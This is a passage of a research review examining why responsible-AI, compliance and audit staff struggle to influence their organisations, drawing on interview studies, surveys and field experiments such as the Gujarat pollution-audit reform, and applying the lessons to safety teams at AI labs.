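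### Launches, metrics and reorganisations

Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, come closest to explaining how a company can welcome its ethics staff and still ignore them. They approached more than 150 people and interviewed 25, mostly current or former ethics staff at large technology companies, plus four who worked on machine learning without an ethics role. Many refused because they had signed confidentiality agreements or company lawyers advised against it, and four of those who agreed refused to be recorded.

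At most one in six took part, so the sample could be biased in either direction. Unhappy people may have been more willing to talk, but those in the most trouble had the most reason to refuse. The researchers also told participants that they were interested in barriers and challenges, so participants could be expected to describe many of them.

Many interviewees said their main problem was a lack of support from leadership, which mattered a great deal when a fix might delay a launch. Executives set the launch dates, and product managers control the people, money and time a fix would need. Morgan (interviewees' names are pseudonyms) said that sometimes no vice-president would support the ethics team "getting in the way of somebody's product launch", because nobody at the top had anything to gain from it. Siva, a director with no ethics role, had never consulted his company's fairness team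 and said that ethical problems rarely came up because the company was well managed. Academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias. Ali and colleagues also asked ten product managers they knew at big firms about responsible AI. Only one of the six who replied had heard of a responsible-AI team at their company. A team that product managers have never heard of can't have much influence on products, though this was a tiny sample of the researchers' own contacts.

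Ethics is also hard to measure, while companies judge teams by a few headline numbers such as revenue or monthly users. James, a PhD student who interned at a company that depended on keeping people engaged, was on a team looking for proof that the harm prevented by slowing users down would outweigh the downsides. He never saw anyone produce such concrete proof. The default was to carry on, so the burden of proof fell on the ethics team rather than the product team. Some product teams assumed that fairness fixes would make their models less accurate, although Dave, who worked in trust and safety, said this didn't happen in practice.

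Responsible-AI staff can also lose influence when their company reorganises. Several interviewees complained about how often their companies moved teams around, which Ali and colleagues connect with Agile, a style of software development based on small tasks and frequent changes of direction. An ethics researcher who can't order a change has to persuade people, and that means knowing which engineer the others listen to and which manager might find the money. A reorganisation can make much of this knowledge obsolete. Suppose a fix needs support from an engineer, a product manager and a director, and each independently has a 70% chance of still being in the same job six months later. The chance that all three are still there is about 34%. A reviewer with formal power to block a launch would lose much less influence, because that power comes with the job.

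This explanation is plausible, but the detailed evidence comes mainly from James, an intern who had three bosses in three months and couldn't find out what earlier teams had tried. Interns have fewer contacts than permanent employees, and reorganisations were stressful for product teams as well. Stronger evidence would be a count of how many of the ethics team's recommendations the company adopted before and after a reorganisation, compared with the same count for a team with more authority, such as security.

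### Objecting without authority

Open hostility was rare. Kate, a PhD student who had worked on AI ethics at several companies, found that nearly everyone said they wanted to help. But anyone who insisted on that help when it would delay something took a personal risk. Companies promoted people for meeting launch dates and improving headline numbers, and Sam said it was risky to be "very loud about putting more brakes on it".

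Dave had started his previous company's AI ethics work and left because of the stress. He expected that if a serious problem appeared near a launch, he would be the one to see it and would more or less have to become a whistleblower, with no protection. Maslach and colleagues link this kind of mismatch between responsibility and authority to burnout.

Several interviewees thought the pressure was worse for staff from marginalised groups. Ayesha, a Black woman, often felt she had to speak up when something terrible was happening, and then had to stay gracious while colleagues attacked her work. Many participants mentioned Timnit Gebru's departure from Google as an example of what could happen.

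Some staff avoid these confrontations by changing their vocabulary. Kate rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to product teams, and told them she was there to help them make a better product. This is a sensible tactic, but some harms don't make a product worse for paying customers. A reviewer who spends years raising only the problems that affect those customers might eventually stop looking for other harms.

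For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Metcalf, Moss and boyd interviewed 17 people, nearly all of them "ethics owners", the people a company makes responsible for ethics across its divisions. Many were unsure where they belonged in the hierarchy, and it was often unclear whether they should report to someone like the chief technology officer or to a more outward-facing executive such as the chief legal counsel. They also tended to share the industry's belief in talented engineers, technical fixes and the judgement of the market, even though their jobs existed in large part because outsiders had criticised those beliefs. As a result, they often asked only for changes they thought the market would allow.

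Metcalf and colleagues conclude that fast-moving companies reward people for fitting in and make it harder to object. Their interviews can't show that anyone's judgement shifted, because nobody tested these people's views before they took the job. An ethics owner who privately wants a product stopped might ask for a small change because that is all they can get. That person is not captured, but an outsider would have trouble telling them apart from someone who is.

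### How one concern stalls

In this invented example, a company is building a model to rank job applicants, and a fairness researcher finds that it makes more mistakes about older applicants. The reactions to this concern come from the interviews.

The first difficulty is that the researcher found the problem late, because the product team asked for a review only after it had trained the model, a few weeks before launch. A proper fix would require new data. Gabriel, who worked on ethics at a large company, thought most of the anger over such findings would disappear if teams asked for advice earlier.

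Engineers asked one of Ali and colleagues' interviewees what score a model had to reach: "Is it 80%? 85%?" There may be no legal standard to cite, and answering properly requires a long discussion about what fairness means. A fairness concern could be dropped at this point, since Metcalf and colleagues found that companies sometimes treat engineers as the best judges of whether a feared harm is realistic.

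If the engineers agree that the problem is real, the researcher goes to the product manager, who controls the budget for relabelling the data. The product manager agrees too, but someone more senior sets the launch date. The researcher could appeal to a vice-president, who would have to confront another vice-president over a problem that no customer has noticed. Or the researcher could wait for the next version, but by then the product manager may have moved to another team.

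The researcher's concern stalls because no one has to decide before launch whether the researcher is wrong or the harm is acceptable. The model ships without that decision, but the concern is written down somewhere, and an outsider who read the file would see a completed review.

A small minority of Ali and colleagues' interviewees worked at companies that required an impact assessment at the start of development. If the assessment classed the product as a sensitive use, a committee had to review and approve it. Most of these interviewees liked the system.

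For *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) surveyed people who check AI systems for bias and other faults, and 80% of these auditors had recommended changes that were never made. This is only a rough guide to how often recommendations fail, because a single rejected recommendation in a whole career is enough to put an auditor in the 80%. If each auditor had made eight recommendations and companies had adopted 82% of them, we would expect about the same figure.

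Of 43 auditors in the survey, 28 said they needed but lacked a commitment from the company to fix problems within a set time, and 23 said they needed but lacked the power to require changes before release. However, only 12 of the survey's 56 auditors worked in-house, so these figures may describe outside auditors more than employees.

None of the in-house auditors reported lacking the data or technical access they needed, compared with 58% of contractors and half of the independent auditors. The samples are small, but the result supports the case for keeping some reviewers inside the company. An internal audit lead at a social media company said that risk and compliance, separate from the product teams, was "the safest place for us to live" but also the worst, because everybody hated working with that department.

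### What practitioners think would help

Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, asked 26 practitioners at 19 organisations what they would change. The interviews date from late 2019, when responsible-AI work was much less established. Eleven interviewees did this work as volunteers on top of their official jobs, and some of them had trouble getting credit for it in performance reviews. A few interviewees described stress, and some had left their organisations by October 2020, though the paper doesn't link the departures to stress.

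Most interviewees imagined a future in which their company required a responsible-AI review before releasing any new feature. They also wanted product teams' targets to include responsible AI and wanted performance reviews to recognize work that is hard to quantify. Where companies had begun to improve, interviewees credited measures such as a process for escalating problems to management and ways of holding teams to their promises.

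The boldest proposal, a veto that nobody could overrule, came from a workshop at a machine-learning conference, where Rakova and colleagues presented their early findings and split the audience into 13 groups. The attendees had chosen to come to an event on responsible AI and included academics and campaigners, so the proposal should not be read as a request from company staff in general.

These are wishes, and practitioners could be wrong about what would work. Rakova and colleagues report that at some companies that had started to build formal processes, rigid incentives still discouraged people from dealing with the problems they found. Deng and colleagues found that review boards are rare and often lack clear authority. A required review helps only if there are consequences for ignoring it.

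It is also unclear how precise the rules should be. Ali and colleagues' interviewees wanted legal standards they could cite that defined what counts as fair enough. But Rakova and colleagues point to earlier research by Bamberger and Mulligan, which found that corporate privacy officers gained power because privacy law was vague and companies had to rely on their judgement. Most of the staff in official responsible-AI roles also said they benefited from being able to shape their own jobs. Role ambiguity may therefore do less harm when a company needs an expert's answer before it can act, but if the company can launch without that answer, vague rules mostly help the people who want to launch.

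### Do these findings apply to AI labs?

Deng and colleagues say it is unclear whether the research carries over to generative AI, because most of the studies dealt with older systems that predict or classify. They call for studies inside OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Conclusions about staff who work on catastrophic risk therefore rest largely on analogy.

Of the problems described in these interviews, pressure to launch probably applies best to AI labs. OpenAI's nine days of testing before GPT-4o would sound familiar to the people interviewed, and Deng and colleagues found that start-ups gave responsible AI even less support than large companies did. The long delays at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 are evidence against this, since the interviewees described nothing like a company halting its largest project for weeks over safety.

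An engineer at an AI lab who asks for a threshold can sometimes find one in the lab's safety framework, but the catastrophe it is meant to prevent has never happened. Fairness researchers, by contrast, can measure harm by counting the people a model has wrongly rejected. Fairness and privacy staff can also cite laws that predate the current AI boom. In four surveys that compared practitioners' concerns, privacy always ranked first, which Deng and colleagues attribute to regulation.

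OpenAI's record suggests that reorganisations are at least as common at the labs, but they may do less damage there. A report on a model's dangerous capabilities goes to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group no matter who manages the researcher, so it depends less on friendships than a fairness complaint does. Concerns that this procedure doesn't cover, such as political persuasion, could stall as the one about older job applicants did.

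Status may be the biggest difference between the ethics staff in these studies and alignment researchers at AI labs. Many of the ethics staff were junior, came from the social sciences or did the work in their spare time, and product managers could overlook them. Alignment researchers are harder to replace, which should make it safer for them to object, although their company shares give them more to lose.

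Many safety researchers also belong to a community that extends beyond their employer. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises a 2024 ethnography of this community by Ahmed and colleagues, who observed online forums, forecasting sites and prize competitions. They found close-knit networks that relied heavily on trust and reputation, which gave the community influence but risked making everyone think alike. A researcher who cares what friends at other organisations think may find it easier to resist a product manager, but if most of those friends also work at labs, they may share the researcher's blind spots.

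A better study would track what happened to specific safety findings, rather than how staff felt about their work. Researchers could take, say, 50 worrying test results from one lab and, for each, interview the person who found it, the product manager and whoever made the decision. Confidentiality agreements already kept many people from talking to Ali and colleagues about much less sensitive work, so the researchers would need the lab's permission, and a lab that expected embarrassing results could refuse.

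## Surveys and field studies of auditors, compliance officers and risk managers

Auditors, compliance officers and bank risk managers are easier to study than safety staff at AI labs, because there are more of them and their professional associations keep mailing lists. Surveys give a rough idea of how many are burned out. A few researchers have also spent years watching them at work, which is a better way to learn why managers listen to some and not others.

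### Three surveys of compliance officers

In late 2011 two American associations of compliance professionals, SCCE and HCCA, surveyed their contacts about stress and received just over 970 replies. *Stress, Compliance, and Ethics* (2012) reports that 60% of respondents had considered leaving their job in the past year because of stress. About 58% felt isolated from colleagues in other departments or in an adversarial relationship with them, and about 58% often woke at night worrying about work.

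The trade publication Corporate Compliance Insights later ran two similar surveys. *Compliance Officer Working Conditions, Stress & Mental Health* (2022) used 240 responses collected in 2021, and its second edition (2025) used 344 collected in 2024.

| | 2021 responses | 2024 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Feel burned out at work | 59% | 51% |
| "A lot" of job stress, or "extreme" stress | 51% | 41% |
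| Difficulties with anxiety in the past year | 41% | 49% |
| Satisfied with the job | 60% | 62% |
| Feel effective in the role | 58% | 73% |
| Actively looking for another job | 27% | 28% |

Burnout fell by eight points while anxiety rose by eight, but I wouldn't draw conclusions from either change. With samples this small, chance alone would produce a change that large about one time in 18. The two surveys also reached different people, and the first took place during the pandemic.

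Even the estimate that about half are burned out is unreliable, because respondents chose whether to reply. People losing sleep over work have more reason to answer a questionnaire about stress. If only 30% of compliance officers were burned out, but those officers were two and a half times as likely to reply as the rest, they would make up 52% of respondents. The estimate could also be too low, because the most exhausted officers may have had no time to reply or may have already quit.

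The surveys also lack a good comparison group. The 2022 report compares its anxiety figures with an estimate that 18.1% of American adults have an anxiety disorder each year. But the 41% in the table reported "difficulties" with anxiety, which is a much looser standard. Only 19% reported a diagnosis, and that isn't a fair match either, because many people with a disorder are never diagnosed. It would be more useful to compare burnout among compliance officers and product managers at the same companies, but none of these surveys included product managers.

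People who think about leaving also don't always leave. In QIC-WD's summary of the research, role conflict is moderately linked to the intention to quit but only modestly linked to actually quitting.

Job satisfaction is surprisingly high given all this. If 51% feel burned out and 62% are satisfied, at least 13% must be both. In 2024, 90% said their work was important and almost everyone said they were good at it. People can apparently believe in a job that is wearing them out, and this seems quite likely to be true of safety researchers too.

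Some of the stress is specific to compliance. Half of the 2024 respondents worried about personal liability, but few rules make an individual AI safety researcher liable for a bad release. Other complaints would easily apply to AI safety researchers, such as that of a 2021 respondent who felt "responsible for things over which I ultimately have no control".

The 2024 answers also contain a hint of lost influence. Some 64% said top leadership valued their opinion on compliance matters, but only 49% thought their company's compliance programme was empowered to function effectively, and 27% thought it had adequate resources.

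It is hard to say whether relations with colleagues have improved since 2011. The 2022 report puts the share of respondents who said their role strained those relations at 49% in one place and 40% a few lines later. Both figures are lower than the earlier 58%, but the two surveys asked different questions. One respondent's colleagues saw the job as "sales prevention".

### Whom compliance officers report to

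The 2025 edition is most useful on reporting lines. It asked people whom they reported to and how effective they thought the arrangement was.

| Reports to | Share of respondents | Call it effective | Call it ineffective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal department or general counsel | 26% | 40% | 27% |
| Chief compliance officer | 24% | 68% | 4% |
| CEO or president | 14% | 72% | 6% |
| Board of directors | 8% | 71% | 4% |
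| Board's audit committee | 2% | 88% | 0% |

The legal department scores poorly here, and with around 90 people reporting to it, this is probably not due to chance. The audit committee's very high score comes from only about eight people. The CEO and the board score about the same, although reporting to the board should matter most when the CEO wants to go ahead.

Respondents complained that lawyers see every issue as a legal risk and that "Legal wins by default" when legal and compliance disagree. One respondent had a secondary reporting line to the general counsel, who also controlled the compliance budget, and felt "pressured to align with the GC". For an AI lab, this suggests checking who approves the safety team's headcount and computing time, as well as whom the team reports to.

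The 2011 respondents had rated their relationship with the legal department as their healthiest, and 54% of those who dealt with the department gave it top marks. Yet in a later survey, SCCE and HCCA's *Compliance professionals overwhelmingly reject general counsel reporting structure* (2013), 88% opposed letting the general counsel also serve as compliance officer. I don't think these results conflict. A company's lawyer has a duty to defend the company, which can make them the wrong person to oversee compliance even if they work well with compliance staff.

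Gaskin, the publication's editorial director, goes further and argues that the organisational structure is part of the root cause of compliance officers' stress. The evidence is that 60% of people who called their reporting line ineffective had high stress, compared with 31% of those who called it effective. The difference is large, but it is based on people's opinions of the structure, not the structure itself. Someone having a miserable year will probably report more stress and also rate their reporting line lower. Only about 40 people called their line ineffective. A better test would compare the stress of people who report to lawyers with that of people who report to boards, preferably in companies of similar size.

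### Role conflict, burnout and unfinished audits

Academic studies of internal auditors use longer questionnaires and examine what burnout is related to. In *Internal auditor burnout*, Fogarty and Kalbers (2006) used a measure designed for people whose jobs put them between groups, and analysed the three parts of burnout separately. They concluded that burnout among internal auditors was a serious concern and was directly related to several important attitudes and behaviours at work.

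Al Shbail, Salleh and Mohd Nor (2018) later examined whether burnout makes auditors' checking worse. For *Antecedents of burnout and its relationship to internal audit quality*, they analysed questionnaires from 187 internal auditors at listed companies in Jordan. They looked at premature sign-off, in which an auditor records a step as complete without finishing it. A tester at an AI lab would be doing the same if they ran half of an evaluation, saw nothing alarming and marked the model as safe.

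Auditors in this group with more role conflict had a strong tendency to be more burned out. The correlation was 0.54, on a scale where zero means no relationship and one means a perfect one. If the scores follow the usual bell curve, about 68% of the auditors in the upper half for role conflict will also be in the upper half for burnout, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

Ethical tension correlated even more strongly with burnout, at 0.70. The questions about it came partly from a scale for measuring moral distress in nurses, so this is some of the more direct evidence that moral distress matters in control roles. But auditors with more ethical tension also tended to have more role conflict, less clearly defined jobs and more anxious personalities. When Al Shbail and colleagues analyzed all four factors together, ethical tension's separate contribution fell to 0.32 and role conflict's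 to 0.21.

In their model, burnout lowers job satisfaction, which leads auditors to sign off early. Multiplying the two effects (−0.65 by −0.50) gives burnout an indirect effect of about 0.32 on premature sign-off.

I'm not convinced that burnout leads to early sign-off by lowering job satisfaction. The model includes no other path, yet the simple correlation between burnout and early sign-off was 0.62, almost double the indirect effect. The published correlations also imply that, among equally burned-out auditors, job satisfaction has almost no connection with early sign-off (about −0.04). Burned-out auditors in this sample seem to cut corners whether or not they like their jobs. If so, a safety team's love of its mission may do little to stop burnout from affecting its work.

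The study has other problems. It reports that 298 questionnaires came back and the researchers discarded 91, which should leave 207, not 187. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors had no internal audit qualification, so they may have differed from auditors elsewhere. All the information about early sign-offs came from the auditors themselves, and checking a sample of their files would have been better. But people rarely exaggerate their own misconduct, and on average the auditors leaned towards admitting it.

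An Indonesian study seems to contradict the Jordanian one. *Role Stress, Supervisor Support and Burnout in Local Government Internal Auditors* (Novriansa, Aryanto and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 155 government auditors in southern Sumatra. Role conflict had no statistically significant link with emotional exhaustion (estimate 0.10) after controlling for workload, unclear duties and support from supervisors.

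But a sample of 155 is too small to distinguish 0.10 from a true value of 0.2. The Jordanian estimate, from a burnout scale that mostly measures exhaustion, was 0.21 with a wide margin of error, so both studies could reflect the same small effect. Novriansa and colleagues also measured role conflict with only two questions, after dropping a third that didn't fit with the others.

In Sumatra, role conflict was clearly linked (0.26) to depersonalisation, which means becoming callous and cynical towards other people. This fits the pattern among the police officers and prison guards in Maslach's review.

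Support from a supervisor had the strongest link with lower exhaustion (−0.33). This slightly complicates the case for independent reporting lines, because an independent supervisor may not be a supportive one. If a lab moves its safety team from a research chief who understands the work to a board committee that meets four times a year, the team may become freer to object but also lonelier. It would make sense to give the team a good day-to-day manager as well as the board's protection.

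### How far to trust the correlations

Meta-analyses give a better idea of the typical size of these effects because they combine many studies. Jackson and Schuler's old correlation of 0.43 between role conflict and tension is still a reasonable guide to what researchers find when they ask people about both in the same survey. QIC-WD describes the link between role conflict and burnout as moderate, based on studies of mental health professionals.

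Örtqvist and Wincent's *Prominent consequences of role stress* (2006) is the standard later review. Sawhney and colleagues published a much larger one in 2026, which covered 515 studies and nearly 800,000 workers, according to HRD's *Workload isn’t the problem. This is the top workplace stressor*. Role ambiguity did the most harm overall, but People Matters' *Journal of vocational behaviour report* says that role conflict was most strongly linked to burnout and wanting to leave.

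Individual studies vary a lot around these averages. In *Association between role stress and job burnout among clinical research nurses*, which covered 178 nurses in China, the correlation between role conflict and exhaustion was only 0.09. *A study on the relationship between role stress and job burnout* found correlations of 0.34 to 0.38 between role conflict and several measures of burnout among community mental health workers. Novriansa and colleagues list six earlier studies of accountants and auditors. All six found a link between ambiguity and burnout, but only three found one between role conflict and burnout.

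Nearly all these figures are probably too high as estimates of cause and effect. The same person reports the conflict and the burnout, usually on the same form, so anything that darkens one answer will tend to darken the other. A little algebra shows how much this can matter. Let *ρ* be the true correlation between role conflict and burnout, and suppose that the respondent's mood that day, which has nothing to do with either, accounts for a share *m* of the variation in both sets of answers. The survey will then show a correlation of

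*r = (1 − m)·ρ + m*

If the true correlation is 0.2 and mood accounts for a quarter of the variation, the survey finds 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 = 0.40. The apparent relationship is twice the real one. (Careless answers work in the other direction and shrink correlations, so nobody can simply halve the published numbers.)

Personality, like mood, can affect how people describe their jobs. The Jordanian auditors who scored high on neuroticism, a tendency towards worry and low spirits, reported more burnout, more role conflict and vaguer duties. They may have had worse jobs, or they may just have described ordinary jobs more gloomily.

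Bianchi and Schonfeld argue that cause and effect could also be reversed. Örtqvist and Wincent returned to this possibility in *Extending the stressor-strain perspective* (2010), which reviews whether the usual models have the causal order right.

*Temporal relationships among role stress, staff burnout, and residents' behavioral problems* followed the same care home staff in Hong Kong for two years. Staff whose role conflict increased also tended to become more burned out, and the link was fairly strong (0.46). A fixed trait like neuroticism can't easily explain that, because it doesn't change much in two years. But the study can't show whether the conflict or the burnout increased first.

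Estimates can shrink a lot when researchers adjust for how people were doing at the start. *Work-family conflict and mental health*, a 2026 meta-analysis of studies that followed workers over time, found a link of only 0.11 between work-family conflict and burnout. Work-family conflict is a different kind of role conflict, so the number doesn't transfer directly, but it is consistent with the small effects that Bianchi and Schonfeld emphasise.

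*A Field Experiment Testing Supervisory Role Clarification* (1993) may be the most useful study for a manager, because it tested a remedy. Supervisors clarified what their staff's jobs required. Role conflict fell in the group that received this help, but it also fell in the control group. Without that comparison, the company could easily have credited the programme with the reduction. The programme had no effect on physical symptoms or on time lost to illness.

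### How control staff gain influence

Three field studies look at how some control staff get their way.

Linda Treviño and colleagues (2014), in *Legitimating the Legitimate*, studied corporate ethics and compliance officers. Outsiders mostly accept that these officers should exist, since the law encourages companies to appoint them. The officers still had to persuade colleagues that they were legitimate, and building relationships was a large part of the work. AI safety teams are in a similar position. Regulators and journalists may take it for granted that a lab needs one, while engineers working to a deadline may question its purpose.

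This kind of relationship-building takes time that overworked people don't have. Many of the compliance officers surveyed in 2024 wanted to use any extra hours to spend more time with business leaders and learn about their problems, but daily emergencies kept getting in the way. An understaffed team may therefore lose influence as well as become exhausted, even if nobody in management opposes it.

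Matthew Hall, Anette Mikes and Yuval Millo (2015) followed risk managers at two British banks over five years for *How Do Risk Managers Become Influential?* One group built tools, such as reports, models and procedures for assessing a risk, that people elsewhere in the bank used in their own decisions, and it became influential. The other group stayed more apart from the business and had a narrower influence.

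A good tool has an advantage over a good argument because it still works when its maker is absent. If an AI safety team writes an automatic test for dangerous behaviour and gets engineers to run it on every new version of a model, the team no longer has to find out about each version and ask for a meeting. The test is also more likely to survive a reorganisation than a friendship with a product manager is.

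Ruthanne Huising's *To Hive or to Hold?* (2015) is about safety professionals who oversaw research laboratories at a university. They had formal authority over the scientists, but that didn't guarantee compliance. Huising compared a group that handed off its menial chores in the labs, as professionals often do, with one that kept doing them. Only the group that kept doing the chores got scientists to comply willingly.

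This might work because someone who regularly turns up to do a dull but necessary job learns how the lab operates and which rules are a nuisance. The scientists also get to know that person as useful before being told to stop something. At an AI lab, safety staff might clean up test data or help an engineer work out why a safety filter keeps blocking harmless requests. Such work doesn't look impressive in a promotion file, so a lab that wanted more of it would have to reward it deliberately.

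Huising's result also suggests that stop authority would not solve everything. Formal power matters most in the rare case that reaches an open confrontation. In the hundreds of smaller decisions before that, a reviewer depends on engineers to volunteer information and make changes that nobody has formally ordered.

This evidence covers only two banks and two groups of safety officers, and the direction of cause is again uncertain. Managers may have adopted one bank's tools because they already respected the people who built them. A chief executive who cared about risk could also have been responsible for both the tools and the influence. Field researchers can observe much more of this than a survey can capture, but they can't observe what would have happened in the same five years under a different chief executive.

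### What the influence costs

All these methods can weaken review because they bring reviewers closer to the people they check. Kwak's theory of cultural capture predicts that this closeness will soften a reviewer's judgement. Reviewers who need the lab's goodwill also have a practical reason to go easy, since each serious objection loses them some of it.

A safety team that is close to managers can still get more problems fixed than a distant one, even if it raises fewer. For example, if a distant team raises 90 of every 100 safety problems it finds and managers fix 30% of those, 27 get fixed. If managers fix 60% of what a closer team raises, that team needs to raise only 45 problems to match the distant team, and if it raises 70, managers fix 42.

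That arithmetic treats all problems as equal, so it could be badly wrong. The friendly team will be most tempted to drop the objection that would delay a launch by three months and infuriate everyone, and that objection may be the one that matters most. A lab that counts fixes would miss this and rate the friendly team highly.

Tools carry different risks. Busy managers may only use a tool if its makers leave out whatever is hard to measure or unwelcome. Once an entire company relies on a test, engineers learn how to pass it, and the safety team has a stake in the test's reputation. If a model passes and then does something alarming, the team has to admit that its own test failed. Internal auditors have a sensible convention of not reviewing work they were recently responsible for. A lab could likewise ask people who didn't build a test to look for what it misses.

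Helping and checking the same people may also be hard on staff, though perhaps no harder than being left out of meetings. Novriansa and colleagues found a link between cynicism and role conflict among auditors in Sumatra, who had to supervise government offices while also acting as their consultants.

None of the surveys can show whether auditors, compliance officers or risk managers have already become too close to the people they oversee. Between 2021 and 2024, the share of compliance officers who felt effective rose from 58% to 73%, and the share who felt respected by colleagues rose from 68% to 76%. These increases could mean that companies have started taking compliance officers more seriously, or that more officers have been captured, since captured officers would also feel respected and effective.

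## Experiments on auditors' independence

Experiments can sometimes detect capture that surveys miss, especially when researchers can check the auditors' verdicts against an independent measurement.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chooses and pays its own auditor. The High Court set up the system with safeguards meant to keep auditors honest. The regulator must recertify auditors every two years, no firm may audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and auditors who file false reports can lose their certificates.

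These safeguards did little. On average, plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so many auditors can't have been taking all the required measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, redesigned the system with the regulator and tested the new version for two years. They randomly picked about half of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat for the new system. The researchers assigned each of these plants a random auditor, whom the plant had to accept. Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, regardless of what they reported. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.

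In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how well their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the experiment, the engineers also took repeat readings at some of the ordinary plants, where the auditors didn't expect them. The table gives the shares implied by the study's estimates for all pollutants combined. "Just under the limit" means 75% to 100% of the limit.

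| Share of readings | Ordinary plants | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Within the legal limit, according to the auditor | 85% | 67% |
| Within the legal limit, according to the engineers | 56% | 62% |
| Just under the limit, according to the auditor | 37% | 18% |
| Just under the limit, according to the engineers | 10% | 9% |

At ordinary plants, the auditors' pass rate was 29 percentage points higher than the engineers'. Under the new system the gap was 5 points, so false "compliant" readings fell by about 80%. Roughly 30% of plants filed no audit in a given year, which could have distorted the comparison. But adjusting for the kinds of plant that did file only reduced the improvement from 23 points to 19.

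The same audit firms reported more honestly under the new system because its terms were different, so the improvement didn't come simply from attracting better auditors. In the second year, 15 of the 34 firms worked under both systems at once. When the researchers compared each firm with itself over the two years, its readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants in the new system. An AI lab that replaces a lenient safety reviewer but keeps the same incentives may therefore soon have another lenient reviewer.

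Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's, mostly because of cleaner waste water. The difference depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

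The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the reductions came from the worst polluters. These plants had the most to fear from an honest report, since the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where it found pollution at more than ten times the limit, compared with under 10% where a plant was less than 50% over the limit. Honest auditing helped where the regulator was prepared to act on the result. A lab whose safety staff report every problem accurately could still release a dangerous model if its leaders face no penalty for ignoring the reports.

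### Which part of the reform worked?

Every plant in the new system got all of the changes, so comparing these plants with ordinary ones measures only the combined effect. The results would look the same if random assignment had caused the entire effect and the repeat readings had contributed nothing. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each part separately.

They also doubted that some parts would work on their own. A flat fee from a central pool doesn't stop a plant from shopping around for a lenient auditor. Repeat readings give auditors little reason to be strict if leniency still wins them clients. A randomly assigned auditor who is paid half the necessary fee will still skip the measurements.

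The accuracy pay started a year after the rest of the new system, which helps separate its effect from that of the other changes. During the first year, the pollution that auditors reported at plants in the new system fell, probably because the plants were getting cleaner. At the start of the second year, it jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to ordinary plants. The plants are unlikely to have become dirtier at exactly that moment, so the auditors probably became more honest.

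However, the jump is less convincing than the main result because the change behind it wasn't randomised. The researchers reallocated auditors at the start of the second year. They also showed each auditor how the pay formula would have scored their first-year readings, so some may have improved because they learned how inaccurate they had been. Accuracy pay also can't explain the new system's whole effect, since auditors in that system were already reporting more pollution than the others in the first season.

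The formula itself is worth a look for anyone tempted to copy it. For each pollutant *p*, the researchers calculated

*Δₚ = (auditor's reading − engineers' reading) / sₚ*

where *sₚ* is the standard deviation of the engineers' readings for that pollutant. They averaged this over six measures of water pollution and three of air pollution, and the auditor's score was

*Δ = (Δ_water + Δ_air) / 2*

A perfect match gives zero, but so does an auditor who reads 0.5 too low on every water pollutant and 0.5 too high on every air pollutant, because the differences keep their signs and cancel out. This probably did little harm in Gujarat, where most of the errors made the plant look cleaner than it was. A lab scoring its reviewers should average the sizes of the errors instead, so that a reviewer can't make up for missing one danger by exaggerating another.

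### Deliberate shading and sincere bias

Many of the Gujarat auditors must have known they were fabricating results, since they reported measurements they had never taken. Detecting bias in auditors who sincerely believe their own reports takes a different kind of experiment.

In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore and colleagues first tested 139 professional auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms. Each auditor read five invented cases that the accounting rules did not clearly resolve. In one, a sports retailer sold lifetime memberships and counted all the fees as income in the first year. Half the auditors were told they were the company's external auditor, and half that they worked for an outside investor considering investing in the company. The company's auditors accepted the accounts 29% of the time and the investor's auditors 21%. Chance alone would produce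 a gap that large about one time in 27.

These auditors had unusually good reasons to be careful, because they had all recently moved from Arthur Andersen after it collapsed and the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias". But there was no neutral group, so the investor's auditors may have been too harsh, rather than the company's auditors too lenient. The auditors' own valuations also favoured whoever had hired them, but by a smaller amount that was not statistically significant.

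So the role affected the verdict, but this experiment couldn't show whether the auditors believed what they wrote. To test that, the researchers recruited 112 people around two Pittsburgh universities and put them in groups of four, made up of a buyer, a seller and an adviser for each. Everyone read the same description of a small company that was for sale. The buyer and seller each said what it was worth, and the advisers then wrote reports that both sides could see.

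Afterwards, each adviser gave a valuation that only the experimenter would see, and earned an extra $3 if it came within $3 million of a valuation by impartial experts. The experts, eight accounting and finance professors, had valued the company at $14 million.

An adviser who had shaded the public report on purpose should have given an honest valuation in private. But the sellers' advisers privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. That $7.8 million gap was about as wide as the $7.4 million gap in their public advice on the most a buyer should pay. The advisers seem to have believed their own side's case, as the theory of "moral seduction" predicts.

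The advisers were also bad at correcting for their bias. Buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their private figure by about $0.13 million, but that figure was $4.2 million below the professors'. In a follow-up experiment with another 112 people, 57% of the advisers bet that their figure was within $1.5 million of the professors', but only 25% were that close. Asking a safety reviewer to allow for their own bias is therefore unlikely to be enough.

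Advisers whose pay depended on the sale price were not significantly more biased in private than those on a flat fee. In the follow-up, it made no significant difference whether advisers never met their client, sat beside them or spent a few minutes getting to know them. These results are only weak evidence against theories that explain capture by money or social ties, because each experiment had just 56 advisers spread over six groups, and a few minutes of conversation is very different from sharing an office for three years.

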